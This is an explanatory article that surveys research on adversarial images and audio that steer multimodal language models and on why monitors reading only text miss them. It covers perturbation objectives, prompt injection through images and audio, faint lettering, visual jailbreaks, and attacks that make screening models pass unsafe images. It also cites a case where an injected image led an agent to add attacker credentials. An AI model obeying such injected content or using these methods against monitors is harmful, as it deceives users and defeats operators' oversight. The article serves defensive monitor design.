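# Detecting adversarial images and audio that text-only monitors of multimodal models miss

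## How images and audio enter a language model

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, and an audio-language model is one that also takes sound. People use them to read charts, describe photographs, summarise recorded meetings and hold spoken conversations. A text-only monitor checks such a system by reading only text: the user's prompt, a caption or transcript, the model's written reasoning or its answer. An image or a recording can change what the model does without adding any suspicious words to the text the monitor reads.

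In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed LLaVA, an open vision-language model, a chart of a falling share price and asked how the drop might affect investor confidence. The model answered that the drop could hurt confidence and reduce investment. When they slightly altered the chart's pixels and asked the same question, the model presented the drop as an opportunity to buy at a lower price. The altered image still shows the same chart, and neither the question nor the chart contains a written request for good news. The altered pixels can change the answer because of how images enter the model.

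### From pixels to image tokens

Many studies of these attacks use models from the LLaVA family, whose design is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. In this model, an encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a projector converts them into the form the language model takes as input, and the language model, Vicuna, writes the answer.

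The software first makes the picture square and resizes it to 336 pixels a side. With three colour values for each pixel, that is 338,688 numbers. The encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It cuts the square into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 patches. Its layers pass information between patches, so each vector depends on the whole picture, and a change in one corner can alter all 576.

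The language model cannot use these vectors directly. Its developers trained it on text, separately from the encoder, and the two networks represent things in different spaces, so *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) treats the projector as necessary. The vectors also differ in width. In the version of LLaVA-1.5 described in *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projector turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120, the width the language model uses for each token. The projector in the original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), was a single matrix. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a small two-layer network and got better results. Developers first train the projector on pictures paired with captions, until the language model can reproduce a caption from the projected vectors. They then train the projector and some or all of the language model on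 instructions about images, according to the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026).

The projector's 576 output vectors are the image tokens. The model splits the user's question into M text tokens and looks up the vector for each one in a table. The language model then receives a single sequence of 576 + M vectors, all of the same width, with the image tokens first. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) writes this sequence as $X = [E_A; E_T]$, where $E_A$ stands for the image tokens and $E_T$ for the text tokens. The same layers process the whole sequence, and no component forces the model to treat the image tokens as a scene to describe and only the text tokens as instructions to follow.

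A text token's vector is a row of the embedding table, so anyone can look up the word or word fragment it stands for. An image token's vector can be anything the encoder and projector can produce, and there is no table to look it up in. Patches follow a fixed grid whatever the picture shows, so a single image token can mix features of several objects.

Other designs pass on more or fewer vectors. Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). LLaVA-1.5-HD splits a large image into tiles, encodes each tile separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) notes that CLIP on its own compares an image with a caption through one summary vector for the entire image, whereas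 the language models built on it take the 576 patch vectors. Anyone who builds a monitor on these vectors therefore has to know which set it reads, because a monitor that reads only the summary vector uses an input that the language model in LLaVA-1.5 never receives.

### From a waveform to audio tokens

A recording begins as a waveform, a series of air pressure measurements. Qwen3.5-Omni, a model that takes text, images, audio and video, uses 16,000 measurements a second. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how these measurements become audio tokens. The software converts the waveform into a spectrogram by taking a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds and recording how much energy the slice has in each of 128 frequency bands. One second of sound becomes a grid 128 values high and about 100 columns wide, which an encoder can process much as it would a picture.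 Qwen's encoder shortens the grid sixteenfold and outputs one vector for every 160 milliseconds. A ten-second clip, 160,000 measurements long, reaches the language model as about 62 audio tokens.

Those audio tokens are continuous vectors, like image tokens. Other models use discrete audio codes, and the model in the NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team's *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses both. An encoder produces 25 continuous vectors a second, and a two-layer projector converts them to the language model's width. A different network produces the discrete codes by analysing the speech, rounding its result 25 times a second to one of 6,561 permitted values, and passing on only that value's number. The team added these 6,561 codes to the language model's vocabulary, so each code has a row in the model's table of vectors, as a word does. Rounding loses detail, so the team kept the continuous vectors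 for fine acoustic information such as the melody of speech. It kept the codes because a language model can generate them one after another, as it generates words.

Audio tokenizers encode sound at very different rates. Among the systems that *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) compares, BigCodec produces 80 codes a second from a codebook of 8,192 entries, while XY-Tokenizer encodes sound 12.5 times a second, using eight codes each time. Each code represents a small fraction of a second of sound, not a word, so a text filter can't interpret a list of them any better than a list of pixel values.

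Older voice assistants used a cascaded design, in which separate modules converted speech to text and text back to speech, and the language model handled only text (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*). The cascade was slow and lost whatever the transcript left out, so developers moved to models that take audio directly. But because the language model received only the transcript, checking the transcript covered all the spoken input that reached it. An altered recording could still make the speech recogniser write the wrong words, but those words appeared in the transcript being checked. With an end-to-end model, an operator can still run a separate recogniser and inspect its transcript, but the language model does not work from that transcript.

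### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A perturbation is a change, usually limited in size, that someone makes to an input to alter what a model does. Who makes it, and against whom, depends on the attack.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce something its safety training forbids. The victims are the developer, whose rules fail, and anyone the output helps to harm. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in content that a user asks the model to process, and the victim is that user. The stock chart is an example of prompt injection, because someone posts the altered chart on a web page and an investor asks the model about it in good faith.

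*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between a malicious user and a malicious third party, and notes that a jailbreak does not need to be stealthy. An injection has to escape the notice of a user who may look at the picture or listen to the recording, and the attacker has to design it without knowing what that user will ask. Chen and colleagues apply the distinction to audio, where a jailbreaker controls the entire input, including any typed text, while an injector controls only a piece of audio, such as one participant's voice in an online meeting. An injection can reach even a chatbot without internet access, because the user can give it the malicious content. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a picture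 in a marketing email and a photograph in a job applicant's CV.

Jailbreaks and injections also look different in text. A jailbreaker usually still has to type or speak the forbidden request, and the answer is often obviously harmful. In an injection attack, the user's question is innocent, and the answer may comply with every safety policy while serving the attacker.

### How an attacker finds the change

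Researchers call an input of this kind an adversarial example. The idea comes from image classification, where they found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier return almost any label they chose. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, state the standard objective for models with several kinds of input. With the user's text written out separately, it is

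$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x+\delta,\,p),\;y^{*}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the original input, a list of pixel values or waveform measurements, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, a list of the same length that the attacker adds to it. The user's text is $p$. $F$ is the whole model from encoder to language model, which returns a probability for each possible next token. The output that the attacker wants is $y^{*}$, and the loss $L$ measures how far the model is from producing it:

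$$L=-\sum_{t}\log P\big(y^{*}_{t}\mid x+\delta,\;p,\;y^{*}_{<t}\big).$$

The loss uses the probability that the model assigns to each token $y^{*}_{t}$ of the desired output, given the tokens before it. It is zero if the model is certain to produce $y^{*}$ and grows as $y^{*}$ becomes less likely. The condition on the right of the first formula keeps the change small by limiting $\|\delta\|_{\infty}$, the largest change to any single value, to $\varepsilon$. If colour values run from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 means each value can change by at most 8 steps. Other measures of size can limit, for example, how many values change.

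An attacker who plans an injection does not know the question $p$, so they minimise the total loss over a collection of plausible questions. The target $y^{*}$ can also vary with the question. For the stock chart, each question had its own favourable answer as the target.

The search is practical because pixels and waveforms are continuous, or nearly so. A tiny rise in one colour value slightly shifts the encoder's vectors, then the image tokens, and then the probability of $y^{*}$. Because each step is a smooth function, one backward pass through the model yields the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each of the 338,688 values would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The attacker nudges the values in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats. Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's weights.

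Text is much harder for an attacker to optimize than an image because tokens are discrete. The attacker can't change a token slightly and has to try substitutions, with gradients at best suggesting which ones. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) ran an image search and a text search with the same goal, and the text search took about 12 times as much computation. They also calculated that in MiniGPT-4, another open model, a 224-pixel image, which fills 32 token positions, can take about $10^{362{,}507}$ different forms, while 32 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take $10^{128}$. Carlini and colleagues tested text-search methods on problems they had already solved by brute force, and the better method solved 11% of them within the original token limit.

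Converting audio into discrete codes involves a rounding step, and ordinary gradients do not pass through rounding. The waveform before that step is still continuous, however, and Chen and colleagues worked around the rounding by estimating the missing gradient.

Four papers from 2023 showed that the method works against models with image or sound input. In June, Qi and colleagues computed an image from 66 derogatory sentences and found that it also made models comply with harmful requests unrelated to those sentences. The same month, Carlini and colleagues made LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter produce chosen toxic phrases in every attempt. In July, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used images and sounds to inject instructions. They first tried to make an input whose vectors matched those of a written instruction, but this failed because encoder vectors and text vectors lie too far apart. Searching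 instead for an input that made the model produce a chosen output worked. Their examples were proofs of concept, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and the model's first answer displayed the injected instruction to the user. In September, *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such attacks succeed. With perturbations limited to 8/255, its images made LLaVA produce a fixed sentence in 99% of tests, on questions not used in the search, and comply with forbidden requests in 92%. Subtler control was harder. An image meant to make the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome succeeded on 5% of questions at that limit and on 85% with no limit. The fixed-sentence images never worked on a model that had not been used in the search.

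Chen and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of injection through sound, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Chen's team attacked 13 audio-language models with continuous, discrete and mixed designs, disguising the perturbation as natural room echo. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on user instructions that had not been used in the search for the perturbation.

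## What a text-only monitor cannot see

Every text a monitor can read, from the user's prompt to the model's final answer, leaves something out. Whether the omission matters depends on the attack.

### The prompt and any writing in the image

In a prompt injection through an image, the victim writes the text prompt, so the text is the same whether or not someone has altered the image. Du, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) built a test for detectors around this case in *VLMGuard*. They made 12 altered versions of each of 25 photographs and paired the clean and altered images with the same questions. A detector that read only the questions would score both groups identically, so its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

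A jailbreaker's prompt usually reveals more. In a later version of their paper, Du and colleagues tested detectors on two benchmarks of harmless and harmful requests about images. A detector built on a language model and given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.80. The same kind of detector built on a vision-language model and given both the text and the image reached 0.92.

Text recognition software helps only if an image contains writing, and a perturbation need not contain any. The altered images that Zhang and colleagues made worked on models that could barely read. In their experiments, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and a third open model, InstructBLIP, failed to recognise even black words on a white background. An image in which the software finds no text may therefore still contain a perturbation.

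### Captions and transcripts

A caption is short, so it cannot distinguish between all the images that fit it. A colour image 224 pixels a side has 150,528 values. If an attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels, each has 17 possible settings, and the choice among all the altered versions amounts to

$$150{,}528\times\log_2 17\approx 615{,}000\ \text{bits}.$$

The true figure is slightly lower for pictures with very dark or very bright areas, where some values have less room to move. A caption of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can carry at most

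$$30\times\log_2 50{,}000\approx 470\ \text{bits}.$$

This picture therefore has far more altered versions than there are captions, so any captioner, however good, must give the same caption to enormous numbers of different images.

This calculation limits how much two images with the same caption could differ, but it does not measure how much of that variation an attack uses. Most of the altered versions differ only by noise that has no effect on the model, and an attacker's aim can take very few bits to specify. Choosing among twelve objectives, for example, takes less than four bits. A 30-token caption is long enough to warn that an image will make the model answer in French. Captioners omit this warning because they describe what an image shows, and an altered chart still shows a chart.

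Audio also contains far more data than its transcript. A ten-second clip has 160,000 measurements but only about 25 words of speech at an ordinary pace. The transcript leaves out tone of voice and background noise, and it would also omit the room echo in which Chen and colleagues hid their perturbations.

An operator could ask a model directly whether someone has tampered with the image, instead of asking for a description. Du and colleagues tried this on their altered photographs by asking for the probability that an image contained adversarial noise. On images made to attack LLaVA, LLaVA itself had an AUROC of 0.60 and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had 0.59, both little better than guessing. On images made to attack Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision, Phi-3 itself scored 0.76 and GPT-4V 0.78. Newer models may do better.

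A caption can still help stop an attack even when it does not reveal the attack. ECSO is a defence that converts the image to text and uses the caption to re-check the request. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) found that ECSO cut the success rates of two image-based jailbreaks to about 10%: FigStep, which writes the forbidden request in the picture, and VAJM, which uses a perturbed image. ECSO did not help against attacks that worked mainly through the typed prompt.

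In the implementation that *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined, the re-check runs on every request that includes an image, so the low success rates do not show that the captions exposed the attacks. For the perturbed images, the rates are more likely low because the perturbation is lost when the image is converted into words. ECSO should therefore count as a way to neutralise images, since it offers no way to tell altered ones from clean ones.

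### Written reasoning and the final answer

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may be able to tell what swayed the model, if the reasoning mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested whether models mention such influences by adding biasing cues to text and to images. Models, even those specialised in reasoning, mentioned subtle cues in images far less often than explicit cues in text.

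These cues were not optimised perturbations, so the evidence is indirect. There is little reason to expect models to do better with perturbations, since they would have to describe pixel changes that correspond to no object or word. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that some models reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave another, a symptom that a monitor could look for without knowing its cause.

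The final answer is the most useful of these texts, because an attack on a chatbot has to change the answer to succeed. But the monitor can't compare it with what the model would have written about the clean image, so it can only check whether the answer looks wrong by itself. Instructions for a crime do, but an optimistic reading of a share-price chart could come from the attack or be what the model would have written anyway.

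### Images that work as soft prompts

A soft prompt is a set of input vectors that steers a language model as an instruction would. Researchers first used soft prompts to adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. They place extra vectors beside the text's vectors and tune the extra ones by gradient descent until the model does the task well. Because these vectors can take values that no word has, there may be no sentence that means the same thing.

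An outsider cannot normally use a soft prompt against a deployed model, which accepts text, images and sound but not raw vectors. But an outsider can supply vectors indirectly through an image, because the encoder and projector turn its pixels into them. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the pixels so that the resulting image tokens both described the picture and steered the answer.

They tested twelve objectives on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, with full access to each model's weights. Ten covered the sentiment, language, formality or political slant of the answers. The other two made the model advertise the investment scheme Bitconnect or include a link chosen by the attacker. They used 15 photographs and had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each, 40 for making the perturbation and 60 for testing. Automatic classifiers judged sentiment, language and formality, ChatGPT judged political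 slant and advertising, and a text search found the links.

For comparison, the team gave each model the clean photograph with the instruction in plain words. This shows how well each model follows the same request in text, though a real injector could not do it. Each table cell gives the percentage of answers that met the objective in each of three conditions: a clean image with no instruction, a clean image with a written instruction, and an altered image with no instruction.

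| Objective | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Neutral | 66 / 78 / 70 | 84 / 82 / 85 | 63 / 69 / 83 |
| English | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 8 / 31 | 0 / 5 / 36 |
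| Formal | 99 / 100 / 97 | 98 / 98 / 99 | 94 / 13 / 98 |
| Informal | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Democratic slant | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
| Advertising | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Attacker's link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The results broadly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the altered images steer the models about as well as written instructions do, but three of the twelve objectives are poor evidence for it. The models already answered in formal, neutral English most of the time, so images meant to produce such answers had little to change. For the other nine objectives, the altered image beat the written instruction in 20 of the 27 combinations of objective and model, sometimes by only a point or two. Some attacks failed. When the altered image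 was meant to make answers negative, LLaVA's were negative 5% of the time, compared with 3% without it, and InstructBLIP's were less negative than with clean images.

Most strikingly, LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when the instruction was in words and 21% when the image carried it. MiniGPT-4 declined a written request to talk like Harry Potter but did so when given an altered photograph of a lake. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on image descriptions had suppressed abilities in the underlying language model, and that the images brought them back. If so, trying the equivalent instructions in text won't show an operator what an image could make a model do.

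The answers also stayed relevant to the picture. The team asked each model whether the correct label described the altered image. LLaVA agreed in 96% of cases, compared with 100% for clean images; MiniGPT-4 in 67%, compared with 69%; and InstructBLIP in 83%, compared with 93%. For each model, ChatGPT judged an average of at least 95% of the answers relevant to both the question and the image. Jailbreak images made by Qi and colleagues' method, with changes of the same maximum size, produced no relevant answers. A user, or a monitor that compared the answer with the question, would soon notice that something was wrong with those images, but would miss most of Zhang's.

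These results come from fairly large perturbations of up to 32/255 per value. When Zhang and colleagues halved that limit, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%. An attacker who makes the change harder for people to notice therefore loses some control over the answer.

The attack was also much weaker on a model that the attackers could not inspect. The team tested images made for one version of MiniGPT-4 on five other models. The images meant to produce positive answers raised their share from 13% to 47% on LLaVA and from 11% to 31% on InstructBLIP. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, positive answers fell from 28% to 23%, negative answers rose from 5% to 6%, and only the images meant to produce neutral answers had a clear effect, raising neutral answers from 67% to 83%. Even these figures overstate the attack's strength, because the team tried ten saved versions of each perturbation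 and reported the best. That selection may also explain why images made for MiniGPT-4 produced more positive answers from LLaVA than images made for LLaVA itself.

### What attacks leave behind in text

Some of these attacks would be easy to catch from the answer. LLaVA never answered in Spanish when the image was clean, so a Spanish answer to an English question is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. A monitor can also search answers for unfamiliar links or for advertisements unrelated to the question.

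Changes of tone are much harder to catch. LLaVA gave positive answers 13% of the time with a clean image and 41% of the time with an altered one. If one image in a thousand carries this attack and a monitor recognises positive answers perfectly, only about 3 in every 1,000 positive answers it finds will come from an altered image. That is hardly enough to act on, even though the attack triples the rate of positive answers.

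Perplexity seems at first to offer a way around this problem. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish, so it is useful against text attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used perplexity as a baseline for its own detector of altered images, with attacks of the kind Zhang and colleagues devised. On LLaVA-1.6, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.93 for sentiment and 0.92 for spam, but 0.79 for politics, 0.72 for language and 0.62 for formality. On Phi-3, it scored between 0.85 and 0.90 for all five. A quick reader might conclude from these scores that a text-only monitor can detect many altered images.

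Knowing which text the baseline scored changes what these ten figures mean. Zhong and colleagues do not specify the text, though they describe perplexity as a way to find anomalous responses, which would suggest the model's answer. But all ten figures match those Du and colleagues published two years earlier, to the second decimal place, so they very probably record the same measurements. Du and colleagues state in their appendix that they scored the last token of the input, and their results list no additional language model for this method.

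The score comes from the vision-language model after it has processed the image and before it has written any answer. In the template that Du and colleagues used for LLaVA, every input ends with the same words, so the last token is always the same. The questions do not separate the groups either, so the difference must come from the image, which changes the probability the model assigns to that final token. An operator with only the written conversation could not calculate this score. The 0.92 for spam is evidence that the attack detectably changes the model's predictions, but not that the change is visible in any text.

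This also explains why perplexity did poorly on the language attacks, even though they succeeded 99% of the time in Du and colleagues' own check and anyone could spot them by noticing a French or Spanish answer. The score is computed before the model answers, so it can't take the answer into account. The exact figures also warrant some caution, because the clean half of Du and colleagues' test used only five photographs.

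### Faint and distorted lettering

Some attacks put words in the image but make them hard for a person to see. Unlike perturbations, these attacks do not require the model's weights, and defenders may be able to recover the written instruction with software.

*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) first tested which models would follow instructions written visibly in an image. The test image was a photograph of a tiger with text telling the model to ignore the picture and say hello. All the models could read the words, but only the larger ones, including the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Next, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4, followed the instruction. This kind of attack becomes more dangerous as models get better at following instructions, whereas Zhang and colleagues' perturbations worked on models that could hardly read.

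Zhu hid written instructions in 500 photographs of cats and dogs, telling LLaVA-Next-72B to name a particular wrong breed, and asked the model to choose the breed from four options. The model chose correctly for 91% of the clean photographs. When the hidden text changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, which makes the letters very hard to notice, the model named the specified wrong breed 38% of the time. This rose to 65% at 16/255 and 77% at 32/255.

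Zhu computed perturbations on a smaller LLaVA model and transferred them to the large one, where their success rate never exceeded 13%. He lacked the computing power to attack the large model directly, so his results show only that lettering worked better than transferred perturbations. That is still the relevant comparison for an attacker who cannot obtain the large model's weights.

A monitor may be able to read such lettering because the attack depends on the model reading it too. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested written instructions in images on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude, across twelve font sizes and ten visual transformations. They measured the distance between each image and the text it contained, using a separate model that represents text and images in a common space. Attacks succeeded more often when this distance was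 smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. Success depended on whether the model could read the words and whether it then refused. The most effective images therefore tend to be the most readable, at least to a neural network.

An operator's software may be unable to read words in an image. According to *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026), the AI security company DeepKeep reported that skewed or distorted lettering defeated text recognition scanners, while vision-language models still read it correctly. In one test, the attacker's image was in a public code repository. When a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use. DeepKeep named GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the susceptible models, but the article gives no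 success rates and does not identify the scanners.

The sensible response is to use a text recogniser that reads at least as well as the model it protects, perhaps a second vision-language model told to copy out all the writing it can find. Even a perfect recogniser would cover only attacks that contain writing.

### Harmful meaning in visible pictures

Some jailbreaks use ordinary-looking pictures that together convey a forbidden request, which a person could work out by studying them. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) tested four such attacks on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The first writes the request in symbols and supplies a key. The second replaces a dangerous object in a scene with a harmless one, such as a banana, so that only the setting suggests the original. The third does the same with a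 word on a book cover or poster, and the fourth uses picture riddles. In the replacement and riddle attacks, the typed prompt has placeholders where the harmful words would be.

These attacks get past monitors that read the prompt, the recognized text and the caption because each of those texts accurately describes what is there, such as a banana or an innocent book title. The harmful meaning appears only when someone combines the parts, and the models did combine them. In a preliminary look inside Qwen3-VL-8B, Azulay and colleagues found that words for the original dangerous object still ranked high in the layers before the last, although the picture showed the substitute. They also found that the internal signal for refusal was weaker than with the unedited harmful pictures. They conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to the same intent in pictures.

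The strength of that effect varies greatly. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) measures it as the modality gap, which is the attack success rate with an image minus the rate with equivalent text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 30 percentage points on the symbol cipher, where at least one of five attempts succeeded for 41% of requests with images and 11% with text. The other five models had gaps between −1 and 8 points on the cipher. The riddles worked better in text on all five models for which Azulay and colleagues report both versions. Images clearly get past some safeguards that stop text, but which safeguards they get past depends on the model and the attack.

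Written safety instructions are uneven in the same way. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested a text-based defence called SAGE as a system message, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. It also protected Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 against harmful content in images, but largely failed to do so for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini. An operator who has tested safety instructions only with typed requests does not know whether they also work for images.

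Reading the answer works much better here. Azulay and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a small text-only classifier, on the models' answers. It flagged most of the answers that complied with a request in the symbol cipher and rarely flagged refusals. The classifier does not need to decode the symbols, because a successful jailbreak still produces harmful text.

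## Deciding which attackers the monitor must cope with

Anyone building a monitor should first write down who supplies the input, what that person knows about the model, whether the altered input must escape human notice, and what the model can do once steered. Different answers call for different monitors. If a company runs a public chatbot on a downloaded model, its users can study the exact weights and try as many images as they like. If a company uses an agent built on a closed model to pay invoices, attackers never see the model, and their image may have to get past a clerk before it can trigger a payment.

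### Specifying the threat

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on who supplies the input. A user attempting a jailbreak can submit hundreds of altered images and keep the one that works. A third party attempting an injection gets little feedback, but can post one image where thousands of people will load it.

Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or, when it is partial, gray-box. Of the 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box, and 9 more than one level. "Black-box" is too broad a term for planning a monitor, since it covers both someone who knows nothing about the model and someone who has downloaded its near twin. Four levels of access are more useful:

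- The attacker has the full weights, as with any product that runs a public model unchanged.
- The attacker has the encoder but not the language model behind it.
- The attacker has a related model, computes the perturbation on that one and relies on transfer.
- The attacker has only the product, and must write instructions into the image or learn by trial and error from the answers.

At any of these levels the attacker may also know which detector the operator runs, and a detector-aware attack is harder to catch.

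An attacker needs to hide the change from people only if someone will look at the input. If the target is an agent that opens email attachments overnight with no one watching, even an injector can alter the images as heavily as they like. A detector tested only on faint perturbations may miss these heavier changes.

The last item determines how much failure the operator can tolerate. If an attack succeeds on a chatbot that can only answer questions, the user may get a false or slanted answer. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studied visual prompt injection against agents with full access to a computer, which can change files, read private data and run commands. An attack that works once in a hundred tries is a nuisance in the chatbot, but it could empty an account through an agent that makes payments.

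If the weights are public, the attacker can compute a perturbation directly, and the experiments described so far leave little doubt that this works. If the model is closed, the threat from perturbations depends mainly on whether those computed on other models also work on it.

### Universal jailbreaks between open models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough negative result on transfer. The team attacked and tested more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they built themselves. Most belonged to Prismatic, a family whose members differ in known ways, such as the encoder, the language model or the training data, so the team could see which differences affected transfer.

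The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single images that make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They computed each image from pairs of harmful requests and helpful answers, and let every pixel take any value. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and how useful the model's answers were.

The team first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, and models with safety-trained language models were jailbroken as quickly as the rest. None of the images jailbroke any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. The team then computed images against groups of eight models. A single image jailbroke all eight on requests not used to compute it, and took about as many steps to compute as an image for one model. It failed on every model outside the group.

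Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for conditions where transfer should be easy, and found two partial exceptions. The first involved four models that started from the same encoder, language model and initial projector weights. One model was trained on LLaVA's instruction data, and the other three on that data plus additional datasets. An image made to attack the model trained only on LLaVA's data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model.

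The second exception involved versions of one model saved at different points in its training. An image made for the version saved after one pass through the training data lost its effect as training went on. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the model's 30% with no attack.

Some developers skip the separate first stage of projector training and train the projector and language model together from the start. An image made for a model trained this way had no effect on a two-stage model, even though the two models were built from identical parts. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how the encoder's output enters the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

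Their last experiment matters most to anyone who deploys a lightly modified public model. An image computed against eight near-copies of a target model jailbroke the target almost as well as a direct attack would. The two-stage model was again the only one to resist.

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility of transferable image jailbreaks. They suspected that their images were too unconstrained, which let the search find solutions specific to the attacked models, and they suggested that constraining the images might help. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that text jailbreaks transferred among 16 Prismatic models, so the models were similar enough for some attacks to carry over. It treats image jailbreaks as attacks on a model's internal representations, which each model learns for itself, whereas all the models read the same words.

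### Wrong descriptions and chosen sentences on closed models

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported high success rates on closed models, mostly for a different goal. The researchers altered pictures so that a model would describe something else, such as a market scene. They computed the changes on three public CLIP encoders without querying the target models. A language model then compared the target model's description of the altered picture with the target model's description of the picture the attackers had in mind. A similarity score above 0.5 counted as success.

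With changes of up to 16/255 per value, the attack succeeded 77% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77% on GPT-5.4, 82% on Claude 4.6 and 81% on Gemini 3.1. Two methods published in 2025, using the same three encoders, succeeded 36% and 44% of the time on the same ten models, so success rates will probably keep rising. Smaller changes were much less effective. Reducing the limit from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the average on six of the models from 81% to 48%, and the rate on Claude 4.6 fell to 40%. More reasoning by the target model did not prevent the attack. On GPT-5.5, success rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

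In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all describe an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. The examples are selected and come without a success rate, but they show that one image can mislead three companies' models in the same way.

A wrong description can be harmful if a system acts on it. Nie and colleagues took images that were violent, sexual, shocking or showed illegal activity, and asked models to decide whether each was safe. Their perturbations cut the share that GPT-5.5 flagged as unsafe from 76% to 9%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 flagged from 66% to 1%. If an operator uses a second vision-language model to caption or screen images for the first, one perturbation may fool both, even if the models come from different companies.

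An injector usually needs the model to say or do something specific, and a photograph can't represent an instruction such as "visit this website". In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore targeted chosen sentences. They combined faint lettering with a perturbation, within a total limit of 16/255, and again computed the change on public encoders. In one test, the attack had to make the model answer a science question with a stock phrase such as "None of the above". In the other, it had to turn a caption into a recommendation, such as to search for a conference's website.

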